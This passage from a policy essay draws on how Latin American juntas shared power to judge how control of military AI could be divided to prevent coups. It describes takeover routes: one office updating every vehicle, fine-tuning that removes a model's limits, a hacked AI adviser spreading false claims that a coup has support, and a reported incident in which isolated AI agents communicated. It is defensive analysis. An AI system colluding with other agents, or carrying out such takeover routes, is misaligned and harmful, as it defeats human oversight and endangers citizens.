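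The plan for Autowarcom need not give one officer operational control of every drone. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* says the command's job is to build and provide systems for the rest of the military, which could leave other commanders to use them. But the command's approved mission also includes delivering "persistent combat power". Whether it will direct operations itself matters more for coup risk than how many companies it buys from.

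### Objections to dividing control

The most obvious military objection to dividing control is that it takes time. If machines must react in seconds, waiting for a committee's approval could lose a battle. Officers who revised the US targeting doctrine in April 2026 wrote that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

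In an invented example of the trade-off, five officials share control of an autonomous force, and one wants to use it for a coup. Each of the other four has a 20 per cent chance of joining him. In a foreign attack, each of the five has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the plotter gets them | Chance of approving a response in time |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 18% | 99% |
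| Four of five | 3% | 92% |
| All five | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring four approvals reduces readiness somewhat but makes the system much safer, while requiring all five would be reckless in a war. The figures are valid only if the officials decide independently. If the plotter had appointed the other four, his chances would be much better than those in the table. Commanders could also authorise defences against incoming missiles in advance and reserve multiple approvals for slower decisions, such as sending machines into the country's own cities.

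Dividing control would also cost more, because the military would have to test, secure and maintain several systems that do similar work. Some of this duplication has military value. Replacing Claude took months, and the Pentagon would have been less dependent on it if a second supplier had already been working on its classified networks. NSPM-11's call for diverse suppliers suggests that officials accept part of the expense. Separate command systems, with their own codes and staff, would be harder to justify by their military value, because they would mainly protect against the same officials who would have to fund them.

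A more serious difficulty is that vetoes can weaken elected civilians. A president's lawful order could fail because unelected officers withheld approval, or because a company had trained its model to interpret the law differently. Giving some vetoes to courts or members of Congress, or limiting vetoes to domestic uses of force, would partly address this. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so their obedience to civilians is conditional. Still, people who can block a coup can usually block other things, and may do so for their own purposes.

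Sharing powerful AI gives thieves more targets. If each organisation holding a dangerous model had a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, then with five holders the chance of at least one theft that year would be nearly 10 per cent. Forethought accepts that a single centralised project might protect its models better. But several bodies can supervise a model without each having a copy, for example by inspecting it where it is stored and reviewing records of its use. This would keep the number of targets low, although the inspectors would depend on whoever controls the building and the records.

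## How far the junta evidence applies to military AI

No junta commanded autonomous weapons, so any lesson for military AI must be inferred from how officers controlled soldiers, ships and aircraft. The inference is safest for rules that worked because of who held force or information, which would matter for machines too, and weakest for rules that worked because people could disobey. The table pairs four features of the juntas with their nearest counterparts in military AI. No armed force is known to have tested these counterparts against an attempted coup.

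| Feature of the juntas | Nearest counterpart in military AI | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Partners had forces of their own as well as votes | Separate systems and operators for each service | A service can refuse an order and keep its machines working |
| The president held no command | Those who set tasks cannot alter the system | Neither group can replace or bypass the other |
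| Terms ended on a set date | Authority to direct the machines expires | The holder cannot renew it alone |
| Partners could see early what the others were doing | Shared logs of orders and changes | Each partner gets a full record that nobody else can cut off |

### Forces of their own

A junta member's vote carried little weight unless he commanded troops. Ríos Montt's two partners in Guatemala had no services of their own and lost their seats within eleven weeks. But a force could also belong to one service and obey another. El Diario del Juicio (1985), a newspaper that covered the trial of Argentina's commanders, reported that air force men ran Mansión Seré, a secret prison near Buenos Aires, but took operational orders from the army's First Corps. It called them a unit "on loan". Similarly, one service could own autonomous vehicles whose software follows another service's orders.

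Suppose an army, a navy and an air force each run 1,000 autonomous vehicles, so each nominally controls a third of the force. All 3,000 vehicles use the same model, and one technical office can update it. If the services cannot refuse an update, that office controls the whole force, because it could make every vehicle ignore its commanders.

| Arrangement | Largest force under one authority | Could that authority act alone? |
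|---|---|---|
| One model, one update office | 3,000 | Yes |
| Three models, one update office | 3,000 | Yes |
| Three models, each service controls its own updates | 1,000 | Not against the other two together |
| The same, but one service has 1,800 vehicles and the others 600 each | 1,800 | Perhaps, since it outnumbers the other two by three to two |

Buying three different models does not divide control if one office can change them all. Giving each service authority over its own updates helps, but two services with 1,000 vehicles each could still combine against the third. In the fourth arrangement, the largest service has 60 per cent of the vehicles. Under the coalition model, it rules alone if a bare majority of force is enough. If it needs two-thirds, it must have a partner, but neither smaller service should agree to join it, because the largest could then expel its partner.

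Like headcounts of soldiers, these totals leave out where the vehicles are and how useful they would be in a fight. The three models would also have to be independent in practice. Forethought warns that AI systems designing weapons in a hurry might reuse much of the same software, so a few flaws could expose most of a country's autonomous forces to hacking.

### Setting tasks and altering the system

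When Argentina's commanders obeyed their fourth-man rule, the president commanded no troops. The closest equivalent for military AI would be to let one group send AI-controlled vehicles on missions and another change how the model controlling them behaves. If the model refused unlawful missions, a commander planning a coup would need the technical group to remove that limit. A technical group planning a coup would need a commander to send the vehicles out.

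Forethought recommends a similar separation inside AI companies, with different human teams controlling different stages of development and several people reviewing all the code. It also notes that technical staff often fine-tune models, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its original rules. A military unit preparing its vehicles for snow or desert would have an ordinary reason to ask for the power to fine-tune. If the unit got that power, the same people could both set the system's tasks and alter the system.

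The power to dismiss people could also defeat the separation. Pinochet left Chile's junta in 1981, but he could replace the general who took his seat. An official who could replace the head of the technical group would have the same indirect control. Gordon, who held Pinochet's old seat in 1988, refused him anyway, so even someone who can be replaced may provide some protection. But this protection is unreliable, because an official planning a coup could first appoint someone more obedient.

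Separating political office from military command can also leave the officeholder too weak. Viola was president but did not command troops, and the officers who did dismissed him within nine months. An elected leader who could set tasks for military machines but relied on a technical office to make them obey might be just as vulnerable. One remedy would be for the machines to accept a software update only after several offices had approved it, including one that answered to the elected leader.

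### Authority that expires

Brazil's presidents left office on set dates, and its retirement law prevented generals from staying in command for decades. Similarly, the codes that let an official direct a military AI force could expire on a set date unless other bodies renewed them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests a related sunset clause for any government-led AI project, which would end an arrangement unless lawmakers extended it.

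Automatic expiry might work better than the juntas' written limits. The clause that let Videla hold three posts had no end date, so his opponents needed a majority to stop him. If his authority had expired automatically, he would have needed a majority to renew it.

The vehicles would have to enforce the expiry date themselves, which is hard because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, autonomous military systems may operate where communications are cut. A vehicle out of contact cannot receive confirmation that its commander's authority has been renewed. If it stops on the expiry date, an enemy could disable it by jamming its signals, but if it keeps operating, a plotter could jam the signals himself to keep control of his force. Allowing such vehicles to defend themselves but not to begin new missions would reduce both dangers, though the military could still lose a battle because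 of the restriction.

A handover would also have to remove the previous holder's access. Massera could not take the navy's ships with him when he retired, but an outgoing official might keep a copy of a model or its codes. A new commander would therefore need new codes, and the vehicles would have to reject the old ones.

### Seeing what the others are doing

On the night of Chile's 1988 plebiscite, the official results travelled over the army's network, and the government withheld them from the other junta members. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, Matthei of the air force and Stange of the police had already discussed the chance that Pinochet would try to overturn a defeat, though not with Merino of the navy. Pinochet's side controlled the official channel, so their early warning came from private conversation and the opposition's count.

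Shared logs of military AI would be useless for the same reason if one service ran the only network that carried them. Each service, and preferably a body outside the military, would need to receive its own copy in real time. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that staff should be able to see which model, version, data and rules shaped an output. To guard against a coup, the other services would also need to see who had changed the model and who had assigned the vehicles their tasks.

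AI could make monitoring easier than it was for juntas. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they create records automatically and "think out loud". It wants American law to require that government AI use be fully logged and that signs of suspicious behaviour be sent to oversight bodies. Government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data, so the companies may have nothing to check. A model's written reasoning would also be a poor guide if it did not match what drove the model's behaviour.

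False records could be more dangerous than missing ones. In another scenario from Forethought, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and make it tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support, so officers who might have resisted stay in their barracks. Commanders would therefore need independent evidence to check the logs against, and forces able to act on what they learned.

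### Refusal, leaks and defection

Software built only to obey would not leak a leader's plans or refuse orders, as some officers have done. Brigadier General Jorge Zincke was one of the officers who leaked Pinochet's plan for the plebiscite. He indirectly passed information to an election-monitoring group, which told the US embassy, according to the National Security Archive. In South Korea in 2024, various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, according to Forethought.

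This weakens the first feature in the table, separate forces. De Bruin found that rival forces defeat coups mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist. A navy's vehicles have no jobs or privileges to protect, so they would resist the army's vehicles only if someone had ordered or trained them to. The check might depend entirely on a few naval officers hearing of the plot in time. A plotter who controlled the model would also face no holdouts among the vehicles, whereas 1,000 human crews would probably include some.

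*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum, and the junta evidence should apply much better to a drone that needs a person to approve each strike than to one that chooses its own targets.

Designers could try to make military AI refuse some orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI in charge of dangerous weapons could permit the same kind of disobedience. Forethought proposes systems that would also alert independent bodies if someone asked for help with a coup. Both safeguards depend on nobody being able to remove them secretly in an update.

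Soldiers can't be counted on to refuse abusive orders. The judges who convicted Argentina's commanders wrote, in a passage translated in the International Crimes Database's *Juicio a las Juntas Militares*, that the criminal plan left junior officers considerable discretion to imprison and torture people and decide whether they lived. Many officers used that discretion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the argument that properly programmed weapons could follow humanitarian law more consistently than soldiers do. A machine that reliably refused to kill prisoners would have been better than those officers, but the men who ordered the killings would also have chosen its instructions.

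### Speed and separation

Pinochet needed several years of promotions and retirements to remove his rivals in the army, and his colleagues could watch it happen. A software update might change who controls 1,000 AI-operated vehicles within hours. A thief can also copy a model without its owner losing it, which is impossible with a tank regiment, but would still need vehicles to run it on. Fast updates could help defenders too, if they had kept a trusted version of the software and could still install it.

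Delay can also do more harm in combat than it did in Argentina's junta. The CAL could spend two months on an important bill, and most of the waiting did little harm. An air defence unit facing missiles may have seconds, and *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that autonomous systems may act faster than a commander can intervene. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* would bar a model's output from directly triggering the use of force. This rule would keep people in charge, but it would rule out the vehicles in the example and could leave a base undefended against a fast attack.

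Officials would usually have time to approve an update jointly. They could also decide in advance where the vehicles may go, using geofencing, software that keeps a machine inside a permitted area. Forethought lists geofencing among possible guards against domestic misuse. It would not work as a guard if one office could change the boundary on its own.

All of this assumes that separate systems stay separate. In a 2026 incident, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One incident with AI agents cannot show what military vehicles would do, but the three services' vehicles would need to exchange some data, if only to avoid firing on each other. Testers would therefore have to check that the vehicles did not coordinate in unapproved ways.

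### Legislatures and courts

Nobody outside Argentina's junta could settle its arguments about the charter. A constitutional state has a legislature and courts that did not get their authority from the officers they supervise, so the juntas' record probably understates how well shared control could work there. But the record does not show that these institutions are enough. Brazil's regime closed Congress in 1968 and reopened it when the generals needed a vote for Médici.

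Forethought points out that the only US rule specifically on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. Congress could put limits into law, for example in the defence bill it has to pass every year. But lawmakers often lack the access and technical skill to check whether the military follows them, especially in secret programmes.

A court's order also needs someone to carry it out. Soldiers who receive conflicting orders can follow the court instead of the president, but machines may accept orders only from whoever holds the codes. Codes that expire could give outside institutions a more practical power. If the codes for all 3,000 vehicles lapsed unless the legislature renewed them, lawmakers could keep the president from using the vehicles without having to command the force themselves. This would do little good if the president's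 party renewed the codes without scrutiny.

### What divided control did for citizens

Thousands of people disappeared under Argentina's regime while three commanders shared power. The country's truth commission reported 8,960 disappearances and estimated the real number at between 10,000 and 30,000, according to the United States Institute of Peace's summary, *Truth Commission*. Menon and Gavira Díaz (2025), in *The Nuremberg Academy commemorates the historic Trial of the Military Juntas*, put the number at about 30,000 and note that the current Argentine government disputes it.

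Rivalry between the services may even have made the repression worse. The navy was supposed to keep defensive task groups at its bases, but El Diario del Juicio reports that Massera created an offensive one at the Mechanics School to challenge the army's First Corps for control of the area. He gained two of the nine zones the army had divided the capital into. Three services with their own autonomous vehicles might compete in the same way, each trying to prove its usefulness by taking on more work against the government's opponents.

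Dividing control among the services also divided the blame for abuses. In 1985, the judges declined to hold each junta jointly responsible, reasoning that a rule granting it powers over the repression did not prove that anyone had used them. They acquitted Omar Graffigna after concluding that the air force was not responsible for abuses during his command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina's Ex-Leader Gets Life*. After an unlawful killing involving military AI, the armed service, the software supplier and the office responsible for updates could each blame the others. Logs that outsiders could read would help a court work out who gave the order and who changed the system.

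Separate models and codes might stop one service from ruling the other two, but they would not stop all three from using their vehicles against protesters. People outside the armed forces would have to control any limit on domestic use, because all three commanders might agree to break it.
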